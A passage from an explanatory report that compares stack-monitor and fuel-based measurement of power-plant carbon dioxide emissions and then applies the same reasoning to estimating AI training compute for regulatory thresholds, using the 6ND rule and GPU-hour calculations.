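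According to NIST, the new technique is four times as fast as an S-probe audit and five times as fast as the older spherical-probe method. Speed matters because an audit can take days, and the plant loses money while the testers are there. Faster testers can also measure at more points.

The researchers also tested permanent monitors in the simulator. Two single-path ultrasonic meters were each wrong by 14 to 17 per cent, and a third, in another position, by 5 to 6 per cent. Combining the first two in an X-pattern reduced the error to less than 0.5 per cent. The benefit would be smaller in a working plant, because an operator would adjust the meters to match an audit, which the researchers had not done. Adjustment removes a constant error, but not one that changes with the plant's output. NIST put that remaining error at 3 per cent for an adjusted single-path meter, and the X-pattern cut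 it to under 0.5 per cent. NIST reports similar trends from tests in real stacks.

NIST now expects its methods to measure stack flow to within 2 per cent however much the gas swirls, and hopes to reach 1 per cent. It puts the errors of present methods at "20 % or more". That figure must describe bad cases, since even the uncalibrated S-probe was off by only 6.7 per cent in NIST's own simulator. EPRI estimated a smaller improvement for a working 350-megawatt coal unit. It calculated that better practice could reduce the uncertainty in fuel energy used per unit of electricity, when that figure is calculated from CEMS data, from about 5 per cent to between 2.0 and 2.5 per cent.

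NIST is also exploring methods that depend less on the pattern of the flow. One is to release a tracer gas at a known rate and measure how diluted it is downstream, which gives the total flow without measuring speed. In the exhaust ducts of NIST's fire laboratory, tracer results differed from those of fixed pitot tubes by about 4 per cent or less on average. Another method uses sound with a wavelength greater than the pipe's width, which turbulence should barely affect. It measured the flow of swirling air to within 1 per cent, but in a pipe only 10 centimetres across.

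### What stack data add to fuel records

A CEMS produces hourly figures, whereas American plants report their fuel data monthly. Quick notes that hourly data help carbon-cycle scientists and could help calibrate satellites that check emissions. He suggests scaling the hourly figures to add up to the annual total from fuel, which would keep the hourly pattern and remove the CEMS bias from the total.

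Stack measurement also works when nobody knows exactly what is burning, so an incinerator operator can measure carbon dioxide without a representative sample of the week's rubbish. At the example coal plant, the stack reading includes the 12,800 tonnes from the limestone and excludes carbon left in the ash. However, infrared measurement can't distinguish carbon dioxide from wood and carbon dioxide from plastic, because both absorb infrared light in the same way. The operator therefore still needs evidence about the waste to claim the EU scheme's zero rating for biomass.

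Some operators give up part of this independence by measuring oxygen instead of carbon dioxide, which the American and Canadian methods allow. A fire that uses more oxygen makes more carbon dioxide, but the exact ratio depends on the fuel. For dry gas with 6 per cent oxygen, the American factors give 13.1 per cent carbon dioxide for bituminous coal and 13.8 per cent for lignite. An operator who enters the wrong one of these coals therefore gets a carbon dioxide figure that is off by about 5 per cent.

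Measurement is most useful for gases whose emissions depend on how the plant runs. Two boilers can burn the same coal and release very different amounts of nitrogen oxides, because these form partly from nitrogen in the air at high temperatures. The amount of sulphur dioxide leaving a stack depends on how well the plant's scrubber is working that day. One flow monitor can serve the analysers for all these gases, which spreads its cost. But as Bryant and colleagues point out, a flow reading that is too high makes the calculated mass of every gas too high.

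The operator of a CEMS has to keep buying reference gas, cleaning the probes and sampling lines, and paying for audits. EPRI recommends inspecting the nozzles that keep ultrasonic monitors clean, and replacing their air filters, at least every three months. Arranging the monitors in an X-pattern also requires a second pair of devices.

Instruments sometimes fail, but EPA (2021) found that only 0.6 per cent of the operating-hour data from American plants in 2015 to 2019 was missing or invalid. The share was 1.1 per cent for flow and 0.8 per cent for carbon dioxide concentration. Operators must fill these gaps with substitute values, which are more likely to overstate emissions when the gaps are longer or more frequent, so operators have a reason to repair the instruments quickly.

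## Results of applying both methods to the same power plants

Large American coal plants report their stack readings to the EPA and their fuel use to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), so researchers can compare the two methods plant by plant. The national totals usually agree to within a few per cent, but the figures for a single plant often differ by much more, and researchers disagree about which method causes the discrepancies.

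### National totals and single plants

*Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) compared EIA and EPA figures for 2,900 plants in 2004. The EIA calculated every plant's emissions from fuel data. The EPA's figures came from stack monitors at about 29 per cent of the plants, which produced 72 per cent of the emissions, and from fuel data or a mixture of methods at the rest. The two national totals differed by 3.5 per cent, while the average absolute difference at individual plants was 16.9 per cent.

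Some of these differences came from accounting rules rather than measurement. The EPA counted none of the emissions from biomass and only 30 per cent of those from solid waste, while the EIA apparently counted both in full. At the 252 plants that burned such fuels, the two agencies' figures differed by an average of 79 per cent. Ackerman and Sundquist excluded those plants and grouped the other 2,648, which burned coal, oil or gas, by the method used to produce the EPA's figure.

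| Source of the EPA's figure | Plants | Difference in combined total | Average difference at one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack monitors | 828 | 1.4% | 16.6% |
| Stack monitors for some units, fuel data for others | 285 | 9.9% | 24.4% |
| Fuel data | 1,535 | 3.9% | 5.5% |

Both agencies used the same fuel records for the plants in the bottom row, so the 5.5 per cent difference must come from how they processed those records. Much of it came from plants that sell heat as well as electricity. At 898 plants that made only electricity, the average difference was 1.9 per cent. The difference at plants with stack monitors was much larger, at 16.6 per cent. At the example coal plant, that would be about 393,000 tonnes a year, or almost €20 million in allowances.

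The totals agree because high and low figures cancel out. If 828 plants of equal size had independent errors of about 17 per cent each, the error in their combined total would be about 17 ÷ √828, or 0.6 per cent. A close match between national totals is therefore almost no evidence that the figure for any one plant is right.

The differences also did not fully cancel out. The stack figures averaged 5.4 per cent higher than the fuel figures when every plant was counted equally, but 1.4 per cent higher in the combined total, so the excess must have been larger at small plants. For gas-fired plants as a group, the EPA's total was 14.7 per cent above the EIA's. Ackerman and Sundquist could not explain the large differences at plants that mixed the two methods.

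### Quick's comparison of 210 coal plants

In *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants*, Quick avoided many of these complications by choosing plants that got more than 99 per cent of their fuel from coal and leaving out those that sell heat. The 210 plants were about a third of American coal plants but generated more than two-thirds of the country's coal power.

In 2009, the emissions measured in these plants' stacks were on average 0.7 per cent lower than those calculated from their fuel. For individual plants, the difference varied by ±10.8 per cent, a range of two standard deviations, which should include about 95 per cent of the plants. At the example plant, 10.8 per cent is about 255,000 tonnes, or €12.8 million.

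The two methods agree much more closely here than in the 2004 data. The differences were normally distributed, so ±10.8 per cent corresponds to an average difference of about 4.3 per cent in either direction. That is roughly a quarter of what Ackerman and Sundquist found at plants with stack monitors. The years and the plants differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from mixed plants and record-keeping, and less from the instruments.

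### Quick's case against the stack data

Earlier evidence was mixed on which method was more accurate. Quick reports that in 2009 Evans and colleagues concluded that stack monitors were more accurate than fuel calculations, while Zimmerman concluded that both methods were prone to error. These studies compared tests of varying length on units at unnamed plants, so other researchers could not check the results against the plants' public records.

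Quick divided both figures for each plant by the electricity it generated. Coal plants' annual emissions vary widely with plant size, but their emissions per megawatt-hour (MWh) vary much less, which makes errors easier to see. The average was 2,062 pounds per MWh in the stack data and 2,074 in the fuel data. The standard deviation, which measures how far plants typically fall from the average, was 178 pounds per MWh in the stack data and 137 in the fuel data.

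Real differences between plants, such as in efficiency, should appear in both data sets, and measurement errors should add to the spread. If the errors are unrelated to the plants' true rates, their squares add:

178² − 137² = 12,915

√12,915 = about 114 pounds per MWh

By this reasoning, the stack data contain an extra error of about 114 pounds, or 5.5 per cent of the average rate. The standard deviation of the difference between the methods is 5.4 per cent (half of 10.8). The extra stack error would therefore account for practically all the disagreement, and almost none would come from errors in the fuel data.

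Quick made the same argument with two regressions, each of which fits a straight line that predicts one rate from the other. When he predicted the stack rate from the fuel rate, the slope was 1.01, so a plant 100 pounds above average in the fuel data was typically about 101 pounds above average in the stack data. When he predicted the fuel rate from the stack rate, the slope was only 0.60. Random error in the variable used for prediction flattens the line, an effect called attenuation bias. Some plants have a very high stack rate partly because their monitors read too high, so their fuel rates are closer to the average. Quick concluded that most of the error was in the stack data.

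He also found that the difference depended on how testers had audited the flow monitor. Among 112 plants that used a single audit method, the stack figures were higher than the fuel figures where testers used Method 2, as expected from its known bias, but lower where they used either of two modified procedures, 2GH and M2H. A plant's coal records are unaffected by the choice of audit procedure, so this pattern is good evidence of error in the stack data. Biases in opposite directions would also help explain why the average difference was so small.

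The audit method accounted for less than half of the extra spread in the stack data, and Quick could not identify what caused the rest. He suggested that chance errors in the infrequent audits might contribute.

### The objections of Gurney and colleagues

Kevin Gurney of Arizona State University and his colleagues challenged Quick's conclusion in two letters to the journal, in 2014 and 2015, and Quick replied to both. Their main objection was that a wider spread in the stack data need not mean more error, because the plants may have differed as much as those data showed and the fuel data may have understated the differences.

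They were right that the regression slopes add no separate evidence. The correlation between the two sets of rates was about 0.78, and the slopes follow from that and the standard deviations:

0.78 × 178 ÷ 137 = 1.01

0.78 × 137 ÷ 178 = 0.60

Any two data sets with these spreads and this correlation would produce the same slopes, wherever the error lay. Quick's argument therefore depends on his explanation for the wider spread.

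Quick replied that if the stack data were perfect and the variation in the fuel data were random, the probability of the two agreeing as they did would be below 0.1 per cent. This rules out fuel data that are pure noise, but Gurney's objection requires only that the fuel data understate the real differences between plants. For the stack data to be perfect, the fuel data would have to show about 60 per cent of each plant's true departure from the average, so a plant 10 per cent above average would typically appear only 6 per cent above it. Generic emission factors could shrink differences slightly by treating unusual coal as typical, but it is hard to see why scales and laboratory tests would shrink them by 40 per cent.

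Gurney's group also objected to dividing by electricity generation, because this introduces a third measured quantity and because the fuel data had the wider spread before the division. They instead took logarithms of the annual totals and got slopes of 1.002 and 0.995, with no sign of extra error in either dataset. Quick replied that he got the same result with a different measure of generation, the net figure reported with the fuel data.

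The logarithm test is too weak to show which method is responsible for the disagreement. Annual totals vary so much with plant size that errors of about 5 per cent hardly affect the fit. The product of the two slopes is 0.997, so even if one method were responsible for all the disagreement, its errors would reduce the slope by only about 0.3 per cent.

Another objection was that each method supplied only one annual figure per plant, while measuring random error directly requires repeated measurements of the same emissions. Quick responded with a comparison of 173 plants. The two methods agreed better at plants with several stack monitoring systems than at plants with one. Independent errors in several monitors should partly cancel, so he would expect this result if the monitors were at fault. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on the spread of rates, but plants with several monitors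 may also be larger and keep better coal records.

The letters also disputed Quick's fuel-side error of ±1.6 per cent. Gurney's group noted that the scale error he used was a recommended standard, and that the stockpile error came from a conference session where a speaker was asked how accurate he felt the inventory was. Quick recalculated with a scale error of ±5 per cent instead of ±0.25, and a stockpile error of ±15 per cent instead of ±5. The average fuel-side error rose only to ±2.7 per cent. After rounding that up to 3, he estimated the stack error by subtraction:

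√(10.8² − 3²) = ±10.4 per cent

With Quick's original fuel error, rounded to ±2 per cent, the same equation gives ±10.6 per cent. For the two methods to be equally inaccurate, each would need an error of about ±7.6 per cent, far above his deliberately pessimistic figure. However, his calculation includes only the errors he thought of. An accurate scale, for example, does not correct a fuel report that leaves out a boiler.

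The evidence favours Quick on these 210 plants, mainly because of the audit pattern and because the alternative would require very large errors in the fuel data. He did not prove that fuel data are more accurate at every plant, and Gurney's group still considered the evidence insufficient. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that a stack monitor must be more accurate because it measures the gas directly.

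The two sides also used "random error" in a way that could mislead a regulator. An error that remains in one plant's flow monitor after an audit is a bias for that plant, but across 210 plants such biases may scatter in both directions and look random. They then cancel in the national total, but each operator's payment still reflects its own error.

### Later attempts to explain the differences

In *Bias present in US federal agency power plant CO2 emissions data* (2016), Gurney and colleagues compared monthly figures from 2001 to 2009. The median difference across all facilities was less than 3 per cent, but nearly half of the facilities had monthly differences of more than about 6 per cent, and a fifth had differences of more than about 13 per cent. Some of the monthly disagreement may come from timing, for example if a plant records coal in a different month from when it burned it. The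 researchers again could not tell which data set was at fault.

They also compared the disagreement with the cuts required by the Clean Power Plan, a federal policy that gave each state a target for emissions per unit of electricity. In a third of the states, the methods differed by more than 10 per cent of the required reduction. If one of these states had to cut its rate by 200 kg per MWh, the choice of data could change its apparent progress by more than 20 kg per MWh. In ASU News' *Power-plant data flawed, ASU team finds* (2016), Gurney said, "You can't implement and enforce a policy with that type of error."

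Quick and Marland then tried to correct the errors as well as compare the totals. *Systematic Error and Uncertain Carbon Dioxide Emissions from USA Power Plants* (2019) covers 1,065 plants that each emitted more than 25,000 tons in 2013. Quick and Marland corrected the fuel figures for inaccurate emission factors, biomass, and the carbon dioxide from limestone and similar materials, and corrected the stack figures for generating units missing from the reports.

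These corrections were effective, but random error remained. Quick and Marland could not objectively correct the figures for about 11 per cent of the plants. At some of those, the methods differed by more than 20 per cent because of missing units, mistaken plant identities, timing or apparent reporting errors. For example, a report that covers only two of a plant's three equal-sized boilers understates emissions by a third. A better flow probe or coal sample would not fix that mistake, but comparing the total with the other method's would make it obvious.

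### Comparisons in Korea and China

Korean researchers compared the two methods at a coal-fired heat plant in August 2011. Their fuel calculations gave 12 to 19 per cent less carbon dioxide than the stack measurements, depending on which default or plant-specific values they used. They estimated an uncertainty of ±3.4 per cent for the calculation based on the plant's own carbon analysis and at most ±4.5 per cent for the stack measurement. Combined, these uncertainties would explain a difference of only about 5.6 per cent, so at least one method had an error that was not included in its uncertainty estimate, but one month of data from one plant is not enough to show which.

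*Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants* makes a narrower comparison, using stack monitors and a national pollution census to compare the volume of flue gas per tonne of coal. For coal units of at least 750 megawatts, the monitors gave 8,376 cubic metres per tonne, 1.3 per cent above the census figure of 8,271. For units of 450 to 749 megawatts, they gave 10,690, which is 5.3 per cent above the census figure of 10,150. These are averages for air-pollution accounting, so they don't test the carbon dioxide figure for any single plant.

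### NIST's gas burner

Nobody knows the true emissions of a working power plant. *Comparing Methods for Determining Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Stationary Sources*, by Bryant, Bundy and Zong, describes a more controlled test in NIST's fire research laboratory, where a natural gas burner of up to 8 megawatts produced a precise, adjustable supply of carbon dioxide.

The researchers metered the gas supplied to the burner and analysed its composition, which let them calculate emissions to within 1 per cent. A hood above the fire collected the exhaust and sent it into a duct about 1.5 metres wide. There they measured the carbon dioxide concentration and moved S-probes across the duct to find the flow. They estimated the uncertainty of this direct measurement at about 4 per cent.

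On average, the duct measurements were 2.4 per cent below the fuel calculations, with a spread of ±6.7 per cent, according to slides from NIST (2017). The slides describe this as good agreement, since most of the differences fell within the combined uncertainty of the two methods. But the duct measurement was clearly less precise, because the spread was wider than its estimated uncertainty, while repeated fuel calculations at the same burner setting agreed to within 1 per cent.

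The width of the duct was an important source of uncertainty. The researchers knew it only to within 2.4 centimetres, or 1.6 per cent. Because the area of a circle is proportional to the square of its width, this alone made the flow uncertain by about 3.2 per cent. Repeating the gas measurements would not have reduced that error.

The burner test supports fuel calculation when the fuel is natural gas and the meters are very good. It is weaker evidence about coal, which is harder to weigh and sample. The reference value was itself a fuel calculation, so the test could not reveal an error in the gas meter. The researchers also assumed that the hood caught all the exhaust. If some escaped into the room, the duct measurement would have been too low even with perfect instruments.

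## Calculating training compute from model size and training data

Developers can calculate training compute much as power plants calculate emissions from fuel, by multiplying a recorded quantity by a factor. The quantity is the number of tokens that the model processes in training, and the factor is the number of operations that each token requires. For most large language models, a good approximation is:

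training compute = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

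D includes repeated tokens. Another of the Commission's examples had only 61 billion tokens of training data, but its developer trained on them 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the data set instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

### Where the six comes from

Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the software calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

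In the forward pass, the software multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes 2 operations per parameter for each token.

The backward pass starts from the error in the prediction and makes two calculations for each parameter. The software multiplies the error by the parameter and adds the result to a total that it passes back to the previous layer. It also multiplies the error by the parameter's input from the forward pass to find how the parameter should change, and adds the result to a total for many tokens. Each calculation takes 2 operations, so the backward pass takes 4 per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes another 2, for a total of 6.

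Changing each parameter also takes a few operations, but developers do this only once per batch of tokens. A batch can contain 16 million tokens, so these operations add a negligible amount of compute per token.

The rule comes from research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more parameters, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token and used it to compare their training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, later checked it by counting the operations in each part of the model. For six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND estimate.

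### The count for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test because Meta published its design. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

In their report for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent higher than the 6ND estimate. The difference comes mainly from attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same passage. These comparisons multiply tokens' values by each other instead of by parameters, so 6ND leaves them out.

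Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for the missing operations in the forward pass:

extra operations per token = 2 × layers × context length × width

The context length is the number of tokens in the passage, and the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, the formula gives:

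2 × 126 × 8,192 × 16,384 = about 34 billion operations

The parameters require 2 × 405 billion, or 810 billion, operations, so attention adds 4.2 per cent. The backward pass takes twice as many operations for both parameters and attention, so the percentage is the same for all of training.

About 5 per cent of the training used much longer passages, of around 131,000 tokens. For those, attention adds 67 per cent. The average over the whole run is:

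0.95 × 4.2% + 0.05 × 67% = about 7.3%

Adding 7.3 per cent to the 6ND figure gives 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the detailed count.

Even a detailed count depends on the convention for counting attention operations, however. Hoffmann and colleagues count twice as many as Kaplan and colleagues because they include a comparison between every pair of tokens. The lower count fits a language model in which each token is compared only with earlier tokens, which on average make up half the passage. With the higher count, the total for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 4.34 × 10^25 operations. Meta also blocked comparisons between unrelated documents in the same passage, so the model needed even fewer comparisons.

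Every version of the count is well above 10^25 and well below 10^26, so the differences between versions don't matter for the thresholds. The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 per cent.

### Long passages and small models

In a model of standard proportions, attention adds a share of roughly:

context length ÷ (12 × width)

The table applies this to a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, as if all 15.6 trillion training tokens had come in passages of the same length.

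| Tokens in each passage | Added by attention | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 131,072 | 67% | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| 1,048,576 | 530% | 2.4 × 10^26 |

In the last row, 6ND would put the model below the American thresholds when its true training compute was more than twice those thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on passages longer than 100,000 tokens. The table would overstate the compute for some newer designs, which compare each token with only some of the others.

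The Commission's guidelines misstate the condition for using 6ND. Citing Kaplan and colleagues, they treat a model as large enough for 6ND if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the context length, but the condition in that paper concerns the model's width. A model with 1 billion parameters, 20 layers and a width of 2,048, trained on passages of 131,072 tokens, would pass the Commission's test, since a twelfth of the context length is only about 11,000. But its width is well below 11,000, and attention would make its true compute about 6.3 times the 6ND figure.

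The rule is also inaccurate for very small models. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a study of how to train deep models efficiently, includes a model with about 50 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. Its detailed count for training that model on 1.5 billion tokens is 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP, while 6ND gives 4.5 × 10^17. At that size, attention and converting tokens take more operations than the counted parameters do.

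These omissions matter less as models grow. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) expresses them in terms of N for models that keep the same proportions. If N grows by a factor of 1,000 and the passages stay the same length, attention's relative share falls by a factor of 10 and the vocabulary's by a factor of 100. A regulator interested only in the largest models can therefore mostly ignore the vocabulary, but still needs to ask how long the passages are.

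### Designs that change the formula

A mixture-of-experts model contains many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters count towards N. For example, if such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

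Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, meaning that they leave its parameters unchanged while they train the rest. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass, and the error still passes back through it, but the software doesn't work out how it should change. It therefore costs 4 operations per token instead of 6. If a developer trains 10 billion of a model's 100 billion parameters and freezes the others, each token takes:

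6 × 10 billion + 4 × 90 billion = 420 billion operations

That is 30 per cent less than training the whole model takes. Meta froze the language model in this way when it trained the speech component for Llama 3. The reduction is larger if the frozen layers come before all the trained ones, because the backward pass can stop early and the frozen parameters need only 2 operations each.

Many image models reuse the same parameters at different positions in a picture. A layer with 36,864 parameters might apply them at each of the 50,176 positions in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The forward pass through that layer takes about 3.7 billion operations, and a picture twice as wide and twice as high would take four times as many. Multiplying the parameters by the number of pictures would miss nearly all of this work. The European Commission instead used GPU-hours to estimate the training compute of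 the only image model among its examples.

Some experimental language models restrict their parameters to a few simple values, so that additions replace most multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall as low as 0.16 for one such design. But they calculated that figure from the energy each operation uses, not the number of operations. It would be wrong to use it for a threshold in FLOP, especially since the Commission wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision.

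### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model usually generates the text it trains on. It writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes about 2ND operations. If the developer discards some of the text and trains on the rest, the cost for each token kept is:

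6N + 2N ÷ share of tokens kept

If the developer keeps every token, generation and training together take 8N operations per kept token. If the developer keeps one in ten, they take 26N, and applying 6ND to the kept tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the operations. Many methods also train the model on poor answers, so developers do not always discard low-scoring text.

Other models add to the training compute. Developers often run each answer through a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, to stop the new version from changing too much. If the two are the same size, this adds 2 operations per parameter for each token. Some methods also train a critic, a model that predicts how well an answer will score.

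Researchers have not settled on how to count all this. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6 operations per parameter per token, with no separate term for generating text. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses 8 for GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same problem, because it includes the reference model. It uses 14 for PPO, an older method with a critic. Neither figure includes generating the answers. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds 2 for generation and 2 for a reference model to the usual 6 for training, for a total of 10.

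Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on all of them, with a reference model but no critic. Its developer could report 6 × 10^23, 8 × 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, depending on which of these conventions it followed. The highest figure is two-thirds above the lowest, so the choice of convention alone can change the reported figure by more than the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

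Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, calculated how much compute goes to generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. When simple rules scored the answers, updates took about 72 per cent of the compute in the runs with the best training scores. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, that share fell to about 44 per cent, so a developer who counted only the updates would miss more than half of the compute.

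These percentages may not apply to large commercial models. Wilhelm and Kao trained small added components instead of the whole model, which reduces the compute needed for updates, and their scoring model was more than twice as large as the model they trained. But the experiments support their recommendation that developers report the compute for each activity as well as the total.

### Synthetic data

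Synthetic data strains the formula further, because the model that writes the text can be much larger than the model that learns from it. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters trains on them:

Writing: 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

Generating the text with the large model takes 13 times as much compute as training the small model. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the text, the large model must generate 10 trillion tokens to supply the same amount of training data, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 133 times the small model's training compute and close to the European threshold, although the small model's N and D have not changed. Whether the developer must report this compute depends on the law, but any 6ND calculation based on the small model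 alone omits it.

### How much compute developers use after pre-training

Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a language model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler's figure of 1 per cent for later training is out of date because developers have turned to reinforcement learning for further gains. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this shift. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write a newsletter on the AI industry, also say that the leading companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning.

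A reliable figure for the share is much harder to find. The highest public claim concerns Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-software company Cursor. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says Cursor disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning than had gone into pre-training the underlying model. The article also claims that this is now true across the leading AI companies, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

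*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a more systematic estimate by calculating the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. This trend suggests a larger share for larger models, but it may not hold for Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 600 times the size of the 680-million-parameter model. Companies also may not divide their compute in the best way.

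The research organisation Epoch AI considers the public data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Shares of spending can also be a misleading guide to shares of compute, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text. In a study of research and training costs, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. If a developer divides its GPU-hours equally between the two and achieves 10 per cent in reinforcement learning and 25 per cent in pre-training, reinforcement learning accounts for only 29 per cent of the operations.

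The uncertainty is large enough to affect whether a law applies. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If later training added 1 per cent, the total would be 8.1 × 10^25, below the thresholds in California and New York. If it made up 28 per cent of the total, the model would have taken 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds. A developer near a threshold therefore cannot safely use the pre-training figure alone.

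### Planning and itemising a training run

A developer can calculate 6ND before training starts, because it chooses N and D itself. Meta set a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model. To find the best model size and amount of data for that budget, it trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each and extrapolated from the results to a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. 6ND for that plan is 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5 per cent more than the run Meta carried out. With a forecast this accurate, a developer can know months in advance that a model will cross the European threshold.

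The method also lets a developer list each phase of training separately, as the table does for a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active.

| Phase | Formula | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6ND | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 6ND | 6.0 × 10^21 |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens for reinforcement learning | 2ND | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on 1 trillion of those tokens | 6ND | 6.0 × 10^23 |
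| Total | | 1.06 × 10^25 |

If a law excludes one of these activities, the developer can subtract that row from the total. In this example, pre-training alone is below the European threshold, but adding reinforcement learning brings the total above it.

The same table shows the method's main weakness. If the developer forgets or conceals the two rows for reinforcement learning, the total becomes 9.0 × 10^24, which looks just as plausible. A more precise value for N or D would not reveal the omission, because the calculation never included those operations.

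Outsiders also find it hard to check the inputs, because developers often treat a model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets. Any error in guessing these inputs leads to an error in the compute estimate. If a researcher overestimates both N and D by 30 per cent, the estimate will be 69 per cent too high.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers keep a formula for each phase, diagrams of how data moves between phases, a detailed description of the model, and records of the number of tokens and the length of the passages. A FLOP profiler, which is software that calculates the operations in each pass from the model's design, would catch a mistake such as counting inactive experts, but it can't show how many passes the developer ran. A regulator can check a coal plant's reported tonnage against the supplier's invoices, but a developer that collects or generates its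 own text has no supplier with a matching record.

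## Estimating training compute from GPU time and utilisation

Unlike its training text, a developer's chips usually come from another company, which keeps its own records of them. The GPU-time estimate starts from those chips:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

The European Commission writes this as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, not the number of parameters as in 6ND.

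Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of it:

10,000 × 5.18 million × 989 trillion × 0.40 = 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

### What an outsider can check

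An outsider can often check the number of chips. Cloud bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, chip makers know their large buyers, and some developers announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s. The manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed, but the outsider has to know which number format the developer used, because chips typically process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

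Utilisation is much harder to check. It depends on how well the developer's software keeps thousands of chips busy while data moves through memory and some calculations wait for the results of others. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. For the 10,000 chips in the example, an outsider who knew everything except utilisation could only narrow the run's compute to between 1.0 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 35 per cent utilisation would keep the error below a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

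Even without knowing utilisation, an outsider can establish that some runs fall below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. In 90 days, 1,000 H100s can execute at most 7.7 × 10^24 16-bit operations, which is under the threshold. With 8-bit numbers the limit doubles to 1.5 × 10^25, but the run would reach the threshold only if the chips achieved at least 65 per cent utilisation.

Rental records give only an upper limit on training compute, because a customer may use the chips for other work. A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies. If a developer trains in its own data centres, as Meta does, a regulator has no cloud company to ask for rental records.

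In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log from every chip. The regulator would then have to trust the developer's averaging as well as its utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues still prefer estimating compute from GPU time for regulation, partly because chip counts and hours reveal fewer trade secrets than parameters and tokens.

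### Work that GPU-hours include

An estimate based on GPU-hours can cover unusual kinds of training without a special formula. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, chose each move in its practice games by searching through possible continuations. According to Erben and colleagues, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move took about 10^11. A calculation that covered only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the operations. Counting the hours the chips ran includes both steps, but the developer still needs a utilisation figure that is right for both.

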